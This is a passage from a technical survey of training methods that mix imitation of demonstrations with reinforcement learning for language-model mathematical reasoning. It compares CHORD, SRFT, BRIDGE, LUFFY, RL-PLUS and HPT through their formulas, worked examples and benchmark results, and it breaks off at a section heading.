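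Huang and colleagues blame the size of the gradients. In the first 25 steps, the average gradient norm was 5.31 in an SFT run on the demonstrations and 0.18 in a reinforcement learning run. Between steps 100 and 200, the figures were 1.78 and 0.12. If the norms in a combined run are similar, adding the losses with equal weights is close to plain SFT, with a small disturbance from the reward. At these norms, the two weighted gradients would be equally large at a $\mu$ of roughly 0.03 early on and 0.06 later. CHORD's final value of 0.05 is in that range, whereas a fixed 0.5 is far above it.

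By contrast, Fu and colleagues, who trained the same base model as Huang and colleagues, found in a preliminary experiment that the plain sum clearly beat reinforcement learning alone and learned faster than the staged recipe. Because the gradients are so lopsided, differences in learning rate or in how each implementation averages its losses could produce this reversal.

The starting model also matters. With $\mu$ fixed at 0.1, Zhang and colleagues saw the reward rise steadily when they trained a base model, which has no settled way of answering, but not when they trained an instruction-tuned one. The starting model can't be the whole explanation, since the sum did worse than reinforcement learning alone on all three base models in the table (every model except the Llama one). But those runs gave imitation a much larger weight than 0.1.

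### Weighting each token

Decreasing $\mu$ did not remove the problem entirely. The reward still dipped before it rose, much as accuracy does in an SFT stage. The finished model's mathematics solutions averaged 6,081 tokens, nearly the same as the demonstrations' 6,132, so it had fully adopted DeepSeek-R1's style. The coefficient $\mu$ can only raise or lower the weight of a whole demonstration, so it treats key steps and verbal habits alike.

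Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for a weight that depends on the token. Reinforcement learning already uses such a weight, the importance ratio, for text from another source. Its denominator is the token's probability under the model that wrote the text. This probability is usually unknown for demonstrations, so a common shortcut is to set it to 1. The token weight is then $p$, the current model's probability for the token.

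This weight protects the model from surprises, but it made entropy collapse in their runs, falling well below its level in pure reinforcement learning. Without any token weight, entropy had shot up instead. CHORD's second version uses

$$\phi = p\,(1-p)$$

which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and goes to zero at both ends. The three tokens from the first section show how the options differ. Each entry is the push on the token's raw score, before multiplying by $\mu$:

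| Model's probability $p$ | Plain SFT | Weight $p$ | Weight $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.0024 |

The weight $p$ reduces the gradient from the surprising token a hundredfold but barely changes the gradient from the routine token. Most tokens in a solution are fairly predictable, so training mostly makes likely tokens even more likely.

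A small calculation shows why this destroys variety. Suppose that at some point in a solution 80% of the demonstrations continue with token A and 20% with token B, and the model gives A a probability of $q$ and B the rest. Plain SFT settles at $q = 0.8$, matching the demonstrations. Now apply the weight $p$. Since $p\,\nabla \log p = \nabla p$, the average update is

$$0.8\,\nabla q + 0.2\,\nabla(1-q) = 0.6\,\nabla q$$

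This points towards A for any value of $q$, so the model ends up always writing A. With more than two candidates, it likewise ends up always writing the most common one. The extra factor in $p(1-p)$ changes the average update to $(0.8 - q)\,\nabla q$, which is zero at $q = 0.8$, so the model again keeps both continuations in their original proportions.

However, CHORD is very slow to teach tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The update from a demonstration token is largest when the token's probability is one third. At a probability of 0.01, it's about a hundredth of what plain SFT gives, and a $\mu$ of 0.1 shrinks it by another factor of ten. If a problem depends on a step that the model would almost never take, this version of CHORD has little power to teach it, even though the method's purpose is to supply what rollouts lack.

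Zhang and colleagues tested several alternatives, which gives some idea of whether the price is worth paying. The mathematics runs were shorter than the main ones, at 400 steps:

| Weight on demonstration tokens | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations (RL alone) | 55.0 | 12.6 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| $p(1-p)$ | 59.7 | 14.0 | 14.2 | 78.5 |
| 1 for the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy, otherwise 0 | 58.8 | 17.2 | 13.8 | 77.8 |
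| $p$, clipped above 0.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 75.9 |
| $(1-p)^\gamma$, which favours surprising tokens | 34.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 73.4 |

Concentrating on the surprising tokens badly damaged the model. When an instruction-tuned model has a very different style from its teacher, learning most of the surprising tokens in a demonstration quickly seems to be harmful. But this test doesn't separate key ideas from verbal habits, so a better filter might keep the key ideas. The exact formula matters less than focusing on tokens the model is unsure about. Training only on the positions where the model is most undecided did about as well as $p(1-p)$ on mathematics and slightly worse on tool use.

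### How well CHORD works

The main comparison covers CHORD-μ, which uses the falling coefficient with no token weight, and CHORD-φ, which uses the token weight with $\mu$ fixed at 0.1. Raising $\mu$ to 0.3 and then lowering it gave CHORD-φ slightly better rewards during training but made little difference at the end.

| Method | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
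| RL alone | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 77.1 |
| Thorough SFT, then RL | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 | 76.1 |
| CHORD-μ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 77.6 |
| CHORD-φ | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 78.5 |

Both versions beat the staged recipe on all three mathematics benchmarks by one to four points, even though Zhang and colleagues had picked the baseline's SFT checkpoint by its test score. On AIME, which has 30 problems a year, a one-point lead is small even when averaged over 32 attempts. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, CHORD-μ lost ground on MMLU-Pro, while CHORD-φ gained ten points. The token weight therefore seems to protect general abilities that wholesale imitation damages.

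CHORD-φ's mathematics answers were also well under half the length of the demonstrations, averaging 2,444 tokens, compared with 1,423 for reinforcement learning alone. On tool use, both methods gave answers of about 120 tokens.

CHORD-φ kept its advantage on weaker models, at least in that it did not harm them. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same demonstrations, SFT lowered its AMC score from 33.1 to 22.5. Reinforcement learning after SFT raised the score to 36.2, still below the 39.1 from reinforcement learning alone. CHORD-φ reached 41.9.

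Chen and colleagues later ran CHORD as a baseline for their own method, and CHORD's lead over SFT followed by reinforcement learning mostly disappeared. CHORD averaged 32.5 on Qwen2.5-3B and 45.9 on Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 32.2 and 45.5 for the staged recipe. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, CHORD scored 1.9 points higher than the staged recipe but one point lower than reinforcement learning alone. These runs may understate CHORD's performance, since researchers rarely tune another group's method as carefully as its inventors do, but they suggest that the gains depend on the setup.

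### SRFT: weights from entropy

Fu and colleagues let the model's entropy set the balance. Their method, SRFT, adds up four terms. One is the SFT loss on a demonstration, and another treats the same demonstration as a rewarded solution in the group, an idea taken from LUFFY. The other two raise the probability of the model's correct rollouts and lower that of its wrong ones. Two of the terms carry a weight that depends on the entropy $H$:

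$$w_{\text{SFT}} = 0.5\,e^{-H}, \qquad w_{\text{RL}} = 0.1\,e^{H}$$

The weight $w_{\text{SFT}}$ multiplies the SFT loss. If imitation disrupts the model and raises its entropy from 0.2 to 1.0, this weight drops from 0.41 to 0.18, which gives the model time to recover. The weight $w_{\text{RL}}$ multiplies the term for correct rollouts. Reinforcing these rollouts lowers the model's entropy, so this weight shrinks as entropy falls, from 0.27 at an entropy of 1.0 to 0.12 at 0.2, to keep the model from settling on one kind of answer too early.

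Both SRFT weights depend on a single number for the whole model. SRFT can therefore slow down imitation overall, but unlike CHORD-φ, it can't give different weights to different tokens in a demonstration.

SRFT averaged about 59 across five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 54.5 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. In the version published at ICLR 2026, Fu and colleagues report that SRFT beat models trained by reinforcement learning alone by 9.0 points. Fixing $w_{\text{SFT}}$ at 1 lowered the score from 59.1 to 55.1, and fixing $w_{\text{RL}}$ at 1 instead lowered it to 56.2.

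Those two tests change the size of the loss terms as well as the response to entropy. $w_{\text{SFT}}$ never exceeds 0.5, and $w_{\text{RL}}$ stays near 0.1 or 0.2 at ordinary entropies, so a constant of 1 makes the terms several times larger. Large SFT weights do badly elsewhere, so it seems quite possible that a constant of 0.4 for imitation would have worked as well as the formula.

Other groups have not matched SRFT's headline score. Lv and colleagues wrote their own implementation because the official code was not public. Using the same base model and training set, they got an average of 49.9 on the same five benchmarks, almost ten points lower. Chen and colleagues found that SRFT scored lower than reinforcement learning alone on all three models they tested. The reimplementations may have missed something, but until somebody reproduces the original result, SRFT is weak evidence for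 entropy-based weights.

### BRIDGE: learning which imitation helps

CHORD and SRFT fix a rule in advance for when imitation should count. BRIDGE, proposed by Chen and colleagues, tries to learn this during training by measuring whether imitation raises the reward.

It splits the model's parameters into two sets. The main set, $\theta$, consists of the ordinary weights of the model. The other, $w$, is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small number of extra weights added on top. The text comes from the two combined. Ideally, $w$ would maximise the imitation objective on the condition that $\theta$ is the best possible solution to the reinforcement learning problem for that $w$. Solving this exactly would mean completing a full reinforcement learning run for every change to $w$, so BRIDGE takes a shortcut. Each iteration has three updates:

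1. Update $\theta$ on a weighted sum of the imitation and reward objectives, with weights $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. This is CHORD's loss with $\mu = 1-\lambda$.
2. Update a second copy of the main weights, $\hat\theta$, on the reward alone.
3. Update the adapter $w$ to increase

$$(1-\lambda)\,J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta, w) + \lambda\,\big[J_{\text{RL}}(\theta, w) - J_{\text{RL}}(\hat\theta, w)\big]$$

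Here $J_{\text{SFT}}$ is the log-probability of the demonstrations and $J_{\text{RL}}$ is the reward objective. The difference in brackets, which Chen and colleagues call the cooperative gain, compares the jointly trained weights with the weights trained on reward alone. If imitation reduces the reward $\theta$ earns, the difference is negative, and the update changes the adapter in a direction that should reduce the harm. BRIDGE scores both sets of weights on the same rollouts to reduce noise.

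The adapter changes the imitation gradient only indirectly, by changing the model to which the gradient applies. It doesn't pick out good demonstrations or tokens, which makes it hard to see what BRIDGE has learned in a given run.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 32.2 | 21.8 | 42.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 32.2 | 18.9 | 45.5 |
| CHORD | 32.5 | 20.8 | 45.9 |
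| BRIDGE | 36.0 | 24.7 | 49.9 |

BRIDGE has the highest average on all three models, but its lead is uncertain because Chen and colleagues gave each model only one attempt per problem, and two of the five benchmarks are very small. On Qwen3-8B-Base, half of BRIDGE's four-point lead over CHORD comes from AMC 2023, where BRIDGE solved 28 of the 40 problems and CHORD solved 24. On MATH-500, the second-largest benchmark, the staged recipe scored 80.4 and BRIDGE scored 79.0.

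Switching off the adapter's update on the same model lowered the average from 49.9 to 40.3, about the same as the plain sum's score, so the update clearly helps. But the update includes both an imitation term and the cooperative gain, and this test removes both, so it doesn't establish that the improvement comes from measuring the gain.

Chen and colleagues also simulated a faulty verifier by flipping each reward with 20% probability. On Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning fell from 32.2 to 13.9, while BRIDGE fell only from 36.0 to 32.9. Any method that sums the two losses would have part of this robustness, because the SFT loss doesn't depend on rewards. SFT scored 27.9 on the same model, so imitation can limit the drop when rewards become unreliable.

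### Do the two losses share an objective?

Chen and colleagues start from the observation that some imitation updates lower the reward. Lv and colleagues argue almost the opposite: SFT and reinforcement learning optimise one common objective, and a trainer can combine them in one loss "without intrinsic conflict". Their objective is

$$J_\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(y)] - \mu\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

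The first term is the expected reward of the model's own solutions. The second is a penalty for differing from $\pi_\beta$, the distribution that the demonstrations come from. It uses the forward KL divergence, which averages over the demonstrations:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\beta}[\log \pi_\beta(y) - \log \pi_\theta(y)]$$

Only $\log \pi_\theta(y)$ depends on the model's parameters, so differentiating the penalty leaves the SFT gradient. For the reward term, the identity $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$ turns the derivative of an average over the model's solutions back into an average that sampling can estimate. Together they give

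$$\nabla J_\mu = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\beta}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The first average is the basic reinforcement learning update, and GRPO reduces its noise by replacing the reward with the advantage. The second average is the SFT update. Adding the two losses therefore optimises a single, well-defined quantity. The reward has a weight of 1 in this formula, so a coefficient of $\mu$ in CHORD corresponds to $\mu/(1-\mu)$ here.

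The derivation is correct, but it proves less than the phrase about conflict implies, because any two losses can be added to make one objective. Two losses conflict when no single model minimizes both.

The example with tokens A and B makes this concrete. Treat them as two possible answers, where A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, and 80% of the demonstrations still choose A. Reward alone would take $q$, the model's probability of A, to 1. Imitation alone would take it to 0.8. The combined objective is greatest where its derivative is zero:

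$$1 + \mu\left(\frac{0.8}{q} - \frac{0.2}{1-q}\right) = 0$$

For $\mu = 1$, this simplifies to $q^2 = 0.8$, so $q = 0.894$.

| $\mu$ in the shared objective | Equivalent $\mu$ in CHORD | Best probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.817 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.894 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| 0.053 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

At the optimum, the model still gives the wrong answer some of the time because one demonstration in five is wrong. The two gradients there are equally strong and point in opposite directions. Lowering $\mu$ makes wrong answers less frequent, and over CHORD's schedule the optimal probability of A rises from 0.817 to 0.99. It would reach 1 only if $\mu$ fell to zero.

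If all the demonstrations earn the highest possible reward, the conflict also disappears for every value of $\mu$. A model that copied their distribution exactly would then get full reward and incur no penalty. If even a small share of them earn less, no model can achieve both. Removing wrong demonstrations, as Yan and colleagues did for the shared test bed, therefore removes this kind of conflict.

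CHORD's token weight has a similar effect in the example. It changes the derivative to $1 + \mu(0.8 - q)$, which stays positive up to $q = 1$ as long as $\mu$ is below 5, or 0.83 on CHORD's scale. The pull from the bad demonstrations now fades as the model becomes less likely to imitate them, whereas under plain SFT it grows without limit. But the weighted update is no longer the gradient of the KL penalty, so the shared objective in its original form does not cover CHORD-φ.

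The imitation term affects the result even when the demonstrations are perfect. The verifier gives the same reward to a correct answer of 600 tokens and one of 6,000, so only the imitation term favors one over the other. The single best model is therefore a copy of the demonstrator, however small $\mu$ is. This would help explain why CHORD-μ's solutions became as long as DeepSeek-R1's. Its demonstrations and its reinforcement learning problems did not overlap, though, so the style must have carried over from one set to the other.

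Two losses that share an optimum can also have conflicting gradients during training. Early in an SFT stage, imitation lowers the model's accuracy, and while it does, the gradient of the reward objective opposes the imitation gradient.

Huang and colleagues measured this tension on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using correct demonstrations. Reinforcement learning alone raised the model's average accuracy on its training problems to 61%, but it also raised the loss on the demonstrations from 0.67 to 0.81. SFT lowered the loss to 0.35 but reached only 52% accuracy. Their hybrid, Prefix-RFT, lowered the loss to 0.45 and reached a higher accuracy than reinforcement learning alone, so a model can improve on both measures at once if the training method limits how much of each demonstration it imitates.

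## Placing demonstrations among the model's own attempts: LUFFY

A loss that sums imitation and reward terms needs a coefficient to balance them. LUFFY (Yan et al., NeurIPS 2025) puts the demonstration into the group of rollouts and scores it like any other solution, without a separate imitation loss. The balance between imitation and reward therefore depends on how well the model does on each problem.

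### One demonstration in a group of eight

The model writes seven rollouts for a problem, and the trainer adds the stored DeepSeek-R1 solution as the eighth member of the group. The training set contains only correct demonstrations, so this one earns a reward of 1. The trainer then subtracts the average of all eight rewards from each reward. If $k$ of the seven rollouts are correct, the average is $(k+1)/8$, and the demonstration's advantage is

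$$A^* = 1 - \frac{k+1}{8} = \frac{7-k}{8}$$

| Correct rollouts out of 7 | Advantage of the demonstration and of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 3 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 7 | 0 | none |

In plain GRPO, a group in which every rollout fails gives no training signal. In LUFFY, the demonstration gets its largest advantage in that case. The advantage shrinks as the model improves on the problem and reaches zero when every rollout succeeds, so imitation fades without a schedule. It also fades separately for each problem, whereas CHORD's $\mu$ is the same for the whole batch.

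A correct rollout gets the same advantage as the demonstration, so three correct rollouts together outweigh the demonstration if all the solutions are equally long. But every token gets the full advantage, and Yan and colleagues don't divide by each solution's length, so a demonstration of 6,000 tokens contributes as many token gradients as six rollouts of 1,000 tokens each.

If a demonstration were wrong, its reward would be 0 and its advantage would be $-k/8$. Training would then make the demonstration less likely whenever at least one of the model's own attempts was correct, whereas SFT would train the model to copy the mistake.

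Some reproductions, including the one in *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), also divide by the standard deviation. This makes imitation about three times stronger on problems where all seven rollouts fail.

### The unknown teacher probability

For a demonstration token, the denominator of the importance ratio should be the token's probability under DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the demonstration. If DeepSeek-R1 gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the model being trained gives it 0.01, the ratio is 0.0125.

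The ratio makes outside text count, on average, as if the model had written it. For example, a token that appears in 80% of demonstrations with a weight of 0.0125 has the same average influence as one that appears in 1% of rollouts with a weight of 1. Demonstrations are used to show the model steps it rarely takes, so an exact correction would cancel much of their benefit.

In practice, the 0.8 is unavailable. Public collections usually store the text without its probabilities, and computing them would require running the very large DeepSeek-R1 over every solution in the training set. The two models also split text into tokens differently, so their probabilities couldn't be compared token by token. A solution written by a person has no such probability.

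Yan and colleagues set the teacher's probability to 1 for every token, so the ratio equals $p$, the current model's own probability for the token. This approximation is good where DeepSeek-R1 gave one next token a probability near 1, and poor where it spread the probability over several. Lv and colleagues point out that it improves numerical stability but introduces bias, and that it lacks a full theoretical justification.

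LUFFY also drops clipping for demonstration tokens. This has no effect when the demonstration is correct, because the ratio never exceeds 1 and so can't reach the upper limit of 1.2.

With the denominator gone, the demonstration's part of the objective is $A^* \sum_t p_t$, leaving out the overall scaling. Its gradient is

$$A^* \sum_t \nabla_\theta\, p_t = \sum_t A^*\, p_t\, \nabla_\theta \log p_t$$

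This is the SFT gradient with a token weight of $A^* p_t$ instead of 1. So LUFFY computes reweighted SFT, although it treats the demonstration as a rollout from another model. Rewards affect the weight only through $A^*$, which depends on how often the model's own rollouts succeed.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Yan and colleagues prove a theorem about training with importance-weighted gradients. For a suitable step size, after $K$ updates,

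$$\min_{k<K}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla J(\theta_k)\|^2 \ \le\ \sigma \sqrt{\frac{2\,(J(\theta^*) - J(\theta_0))\,L\,\overline{w}}{K\,\underline{w}}}$$

Here $J$ is the objective, $\theta_0$ the starting model and $\theta^*$ the best possible one. $L$ bounds how fast the gradient can change, $\sigma$ bounds its size, and $\underline{w}$ and $\overline{w}$ are the smallest and largest importance weights. The right-hand side shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so training eventually gets close to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero.

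According to the paper, the guarantee still holds when the teacher's probability is set to 1, but that choice undermines the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires the smallest weight to be above some positive minimum, and LUFFY lets $p$ get arbitrarily close to zero. If the smallest weight is one millionth and the largest is 1, the bound is 1,000 times looser than with equal weights. The theorem also gives each whole solution a single weight, which would be the product of its token probabilities. For 1,000 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, that product is about $10^{-46}$. LUFFY avoids such small weights by weighting each token separately, which the theorem doesn't cover.

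The proof also wrongly averages the gradients as though each weight were unrelated to the gradient it multiplies. In LUFFY the two are closely related, because the least familiar text gets the smallest weights. Training can therefore settle at a point where the weighted gradients cancel out, even if that is not a stationary point of the expected reward. Genuine importance ratios would correct for this, but LUFFY's ratio, whose denominator is set to 1, does not.

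Even a valid convergence result would be weak evidence of quality. A model that writes the same solution every time also has a gradient close to zero, because its rollouts all earn the same reward and the tokens it never writes have almost no weight. Something close to this happened in the first version of LUFFY.

### Collapsing entropy and the shaping function

Without further changes, the mixed groups produced fast early gains. Entropy then fell much faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning, progress stopped, and the final model performed about as well as one trained only on its own rollouts. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the weight $p$, which mostly reinforces demonstration tokens to which the model already assigns high probability and does little to reinforce the others. Zhang and colleagues saw the same collapse with this weight when they developed CHORD.

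LUFFY's remedy, which its inventors call policy shaping, is to pass the ratio through a function:

$$f(x) = \frac{x}{x+\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 0.1$$

The demonstration's part of the objective becomes $A^* \sum_t f(p_t)$. By the chain rule, the gradient of $f(p)$ is $f'(p)\,p\,\nabla \log p$, and $f'(p) = \gamma/(p+\gamma)^2$. The token weight, before multiplying by the advantage, is therefore

$$\frac{\gamma\, p}{(p+\gamma)^2}$$

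| Model's probability $p$ | Plain SFT | LUFFY without shaping | LUFFY with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.139 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.086 |

Shaping gives the routine token, with probability 0.95, about the same weight as the surprising one, with probability 0.01, instead of 95 times as much. It increases the weight of tokens with a probability below about 0.22 and reduces it for more probable tokens. The shaped weight reaches its maximum of 0.25 at $p = \gamma$. For the token at 0.01, LUFFY's weight is about eight times CHORD's $p(1-p)$.

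Shaping also preserves variety. In the earlier example, 80% of demonstrations continue with token A and 20% with token B, and the unshaped weight drives $q$, the model's probability of A, to 1. With shaping, the average update is

$$\left(\frac{0.8\,\gamma}{(q+\gamma)^2} - \frac{0.2\,\gamma}{(1-q+\gamma)^2}\right)\nabla q$$

This is zero at $q = 0.7$, so the model keeps both continuations and spreads its probability slightly more evenly than the demonstrations do.

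However, shaping still gives very little weight to tokens with almost no probability under the model. It multiplies a rare token's weight by at most $1/\gamma$, or ten, so a token with a probability of 0.0001 has a weight of only 0.001. Imitation is also weak overall. Even on a problem where every rollout fails, no demonstration token gets a weight above 0.22, whereas SFT gives every token a weight of 1.

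The paper also argues informally that shaping reduces the variance of the weights. This argument assumes that the weights average 1, as true importance ratios do, but the weights here are probabilities, which average less than 1 unless the model is certain of every token.

### Published results

All the runs below start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The GPU hours are for A100 processors.

| Method | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three general benchmarks | GPU hours |
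|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.1 | 47.5 | 192 |
| RL alone | 45.5 | 57.3 | not given |
| Plain sum of the two losses | 40.1 | 46.0 | 1,064 |
| SFT, then RL | 48.2 | 44.8 | 1,040 |
| LUFFY, 500 steps | 50.1 | 57.8 | 616 |
| LUFFY, 860 steps | 50.4 | 61.8 | 1,040 |

LUFFY beats reinforcement learning alone by 4.6 points on mathematics, but the two are almost equal on the general benchmarks after 500 steps. LUFFY leads SFT followed by reinforcement learning by 1.9 points, and more than half of that lead comes from OlympiadBench, where it scores 57.2 against 50.4. It ties with SFT followed by reinforcement learning on AIME 2025 and is two points lower on Minerva. Yan and colleagues report that the lead is statistically significant, but their test resamples benchmark results, so it doesn't account for variation between training runs.

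Lv and colleagues got nearly the same score for LUFFY, 49.8. The baseline scores are less reliable, because Limozin and colleagues found that the SFT baseline was weakened. This also affects the paper by Huang and colleagues, which reports exactly the same averages as the LUFFY paper for SFT, reinforcement learning and the plain sum. These probably come from the same runs, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

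LUFFY needs less compute than the staged recipe, partly because its solutions are shorter and so take less compute to generate. They averaged 2,832 tokens on the benchmarks, compared with 4,646 after SFT. LUFFY's model still imitates DeepSeek-R1's wording a good deal. On BLEU, which measures overlap in wording from 0 to 100, its solutions to 1,000 new problems scored 44.8 against DeepSeek-R1's. The SFT model scored 57.5, and the model trained only on its own rollouts scored 8.8.

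The 50.1 depends on more than the demonstrations, as these mathematics averages show:

| Change | With demonstrations | Without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 45.5 |
| Shaping | 47.8 | 42.0 |
| No clipping of the model's own rollouts | not tested | 44.9 |
| Shaping and no clipping | 50.1 | not tested |

Adding a demonstration to the group without other changes was no better than leaving it out. Shaping then raised the score by 3.4 points, and removing the clipping from the model's own rollouts added another 2.3. Demonstrations change the model quickly, so more of its rollout tokens hit the clipping limits and lose their gradient. Neither change alone helped when the group contained no demonstration, which suggests that they work by making better use of the demonstration.

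The choice of $\gamma$ probably inflates the result a little, because Yan and colleagues tried five values between 0.05 and 0.5 and kept 0.1, which had the highest test accuracy. But *Reuse your FLOPs* also settled on 0.1 after trying 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2.

### When the model's own attempts fail

LUFFY should help most where the model almost never succeeds. Yan and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, using the length of DeepSeek-R1's solution as a measure of difficulty. The easy set has 7,300 problems with solutions of up to 2,000 tokens, and the hard set has 25,400 with solutions of up to 4,000. On the hard set, rewards collapsed to zero under ordinary reinforcement learning but rose steadily under LUFFY.

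The benchmark scores come from models trained on the easy set. LUFFY averaged 13.2, compared with 9.6 for reinforcement learning alone and 5.9 for SFT. Most of its lead over reinforcement learning comes from MATH-500, where LUFFY scored 39.0 and reinforcement learning scored 23.4. Every method scored below 2% on both AIME sets. LUFFY improved the model, but it remained weaker than Meta's own instruction-tuned version, which averages 17.1.

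The training curves show that a demonstration can supply a signal when rollouts don't, but not that the demonstration has to be inside the group. A short SFT stage might also have raised the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to work, and the Llama comparison doesn't include such a run.

### Other ways to handle the ratio

Later papers mostly criticize the choice of ratio. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026), which is about teaching models new facts, objects that the ratio is smallest exactly where the model has not yet learned the fact. Its method, Golden-GRPO, removes the ratio from the demonstration and scales the SFT gradient by the advantage alone, so each token's weight is $A^*$ regardless of its probability.

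*ExGRPO* (2025) avoids the unknown probability by replaying the model's own past solutions. An earlier copy of the model can compute the denominator for these solutions, but they contain nothing the model hasn't already found. The method keeps LUFFY's shaping function.

*RePO* (2026) attributes LUFFY's instability on hard problems to the mismatch between the teacher's vocabulary and the trained model's, and uses rephrased solutions instead. This explanation is doubtful, because LUFFY never uses the teacher's token probabilities, and ordinary SFT on another model's text also requires converting that text into the trained model's tokens.

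The most elaborate correction comes from Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RL-PLUS*. They treat each demonstration token as if it came from a mixture of the teacher and the recent copy of the model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$:

$$r = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{teacher}} + \pi_{\text{old}}}$$

The second term in the denominator keeps the ratio from becoming very large when the teacher's probability is tiny. That probability is still unknown, so LUFFY estimates it as the average of $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and a uniform distribution, which represents complete ignorance. LUFFY also multiplies the advantage by $(1-p)^{0.5}$ to favour tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

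The derivation assumes the uniform distribution equals 1, the same value LUFFY assumes. At the first update on a batch, where $\pi_{\text{old}} = p$, the ratio then simplifies to $4p/(1+3p)$. This gives 0.039 for the token with probability 0.01. A real uniform distribution over 100,000 tokens would assign each token 0.00001, which would raise that ratio to 1.33.

With the extra factor included, the weights for tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.95 are 0.039, 0.57 and 0.22. The surprising token, at 0.01, therefore has less than half the weight it has in LUFFY, although the stated aim is to emphasise such tokens. Dong and colleagues prove that unlikely tokens keep their full update, but the proof leaves out the importance ratio.

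RL-PLUS averaged 53.4 on the shared test bed. The 50.1 for LUFFY in the same comparison is the published figure, and the two papers average over different numbers of attempts, so part of the 3.3-point gap may come from the evaluation. The comparison of denominators is more informative:

| Denominator for demonstration tokens | Average score |
|---|---|
| Recent copy of the model | 41.7 |
| 1, as in LUFFY but without shaping | 44.6 |
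| Estimated teacher probability | 47.5 |
| Estimated teacher and recent copy together | 50.9 |
| The same, with the factor $(1-p)^{0.5}$ | 53.4 |

The 44.6 is close to the 44.4 that Yan and colleagues measured without shaping. The score rises by more than six points between the second row and the fourth, although the weight of the token at 0.01 rises only from 0.01 to 0.039 and that of the token at 0.5 from 0.5 to 0.8. Either training is very sensitive to these weights or much of the difference is variation between runs.

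Dividing by the recent copy's probability gives a ratio of 1 at the first update, so the token weight is $A^*$, as in Golden-GRPO. That choice ranked last here, but it may suit facts better than mathematics, because a fact takes only a few tokens to state, while most of the thousands of tokens in a long solution reflect the teacher's style.

Lv and colleagues got the opposite result on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a method that imitates demonstrations only on problems where every rollout fails. The method averaged 41.9 with the plain SFT loss and 38.1 with LUFFY's demonstration term. LUFFY's smaller weights may have made imitation too weak at the learning rate Lv and colleagues used. Or the full SFT weight may do less harm when the model has no correct solution of its own to lose.

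## Imitating only where the model fails: HPT and ReLIFT

LUFFY keeps imitating a demonstration, with a shrinking weight, until every rollout on the problem succeeds. Lv and colleagues proposed a different method, Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), alongside their shared objective for the two losses. On each problem, HPT trains only on the demonstration or only on the model's own rollouts, depending on how many of the rollouts succeed.

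### One pass through HPT

1. The model writes eight rollouts, and the verifier marks each one 1 or 0. The average mark is the success rate $P$.
2. If $P$ is at or below a threshold $\gamma$, the trainer applies the SFT loss to the demonstration and ignores the rollouts.
3. If $P$ is above $\gamma$, the trainer applies the reinforcement learning loss to the rollouts and ignores the demonstration.

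As a formula:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{RL}} + \beta L_{\text{SFT}}, \qquad (\alpha, \beta) = \begin{cases}(0, 1) & \text{if } P \le \gamma \\ (1, 0) & \text{if } P > \gamma\end{cases}$$

The general version of HPT lets $\alpha$ rise and $\beta$ fall smoothly with $P$, but the experiments use only this switch. For the Qwen models, $\gamma$ is 0, so HPT imitates only when all eight rollouts fail. For Llama-3.1-8B, $\gamma$ is 2/8, so HPT also imitates when one or two succeed.

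If all eight rollouts on a problem fail, GRPO learns nothing from it. HPT instead trains on the demonstration with the ordinary SFT weight of 1, so the token with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99 on its raw score, compared with about 0.07 in LUFFY.

If three of the eight rollouts solve a problem, the success rate is 0.375, which is above both thresholds. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375, without dividing by the standard deviation. The demonstration is not used, even if its solution is much better than the model's three. LUFFY, with three correct rollouts out of seven, would still give the demonstration an advantage of 0.5.

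Even with a switch instead of a mixing coefficient, the relative size of the two losses matters, because a batch contains problems of both kinds. The published formula divides the SFT loss by the demonstration's length but doesn't divide the reinforcement learning loss by the rollout's. Taken literally, this gives each token of a 6,000-token demonstration a weight of 1/6,000 and each token of a correct rollout in the second example a weight of 0.625/8, about 470 times as much. The code may scale the losses differently, but any scaling sets some balance between them.

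### HPT's results

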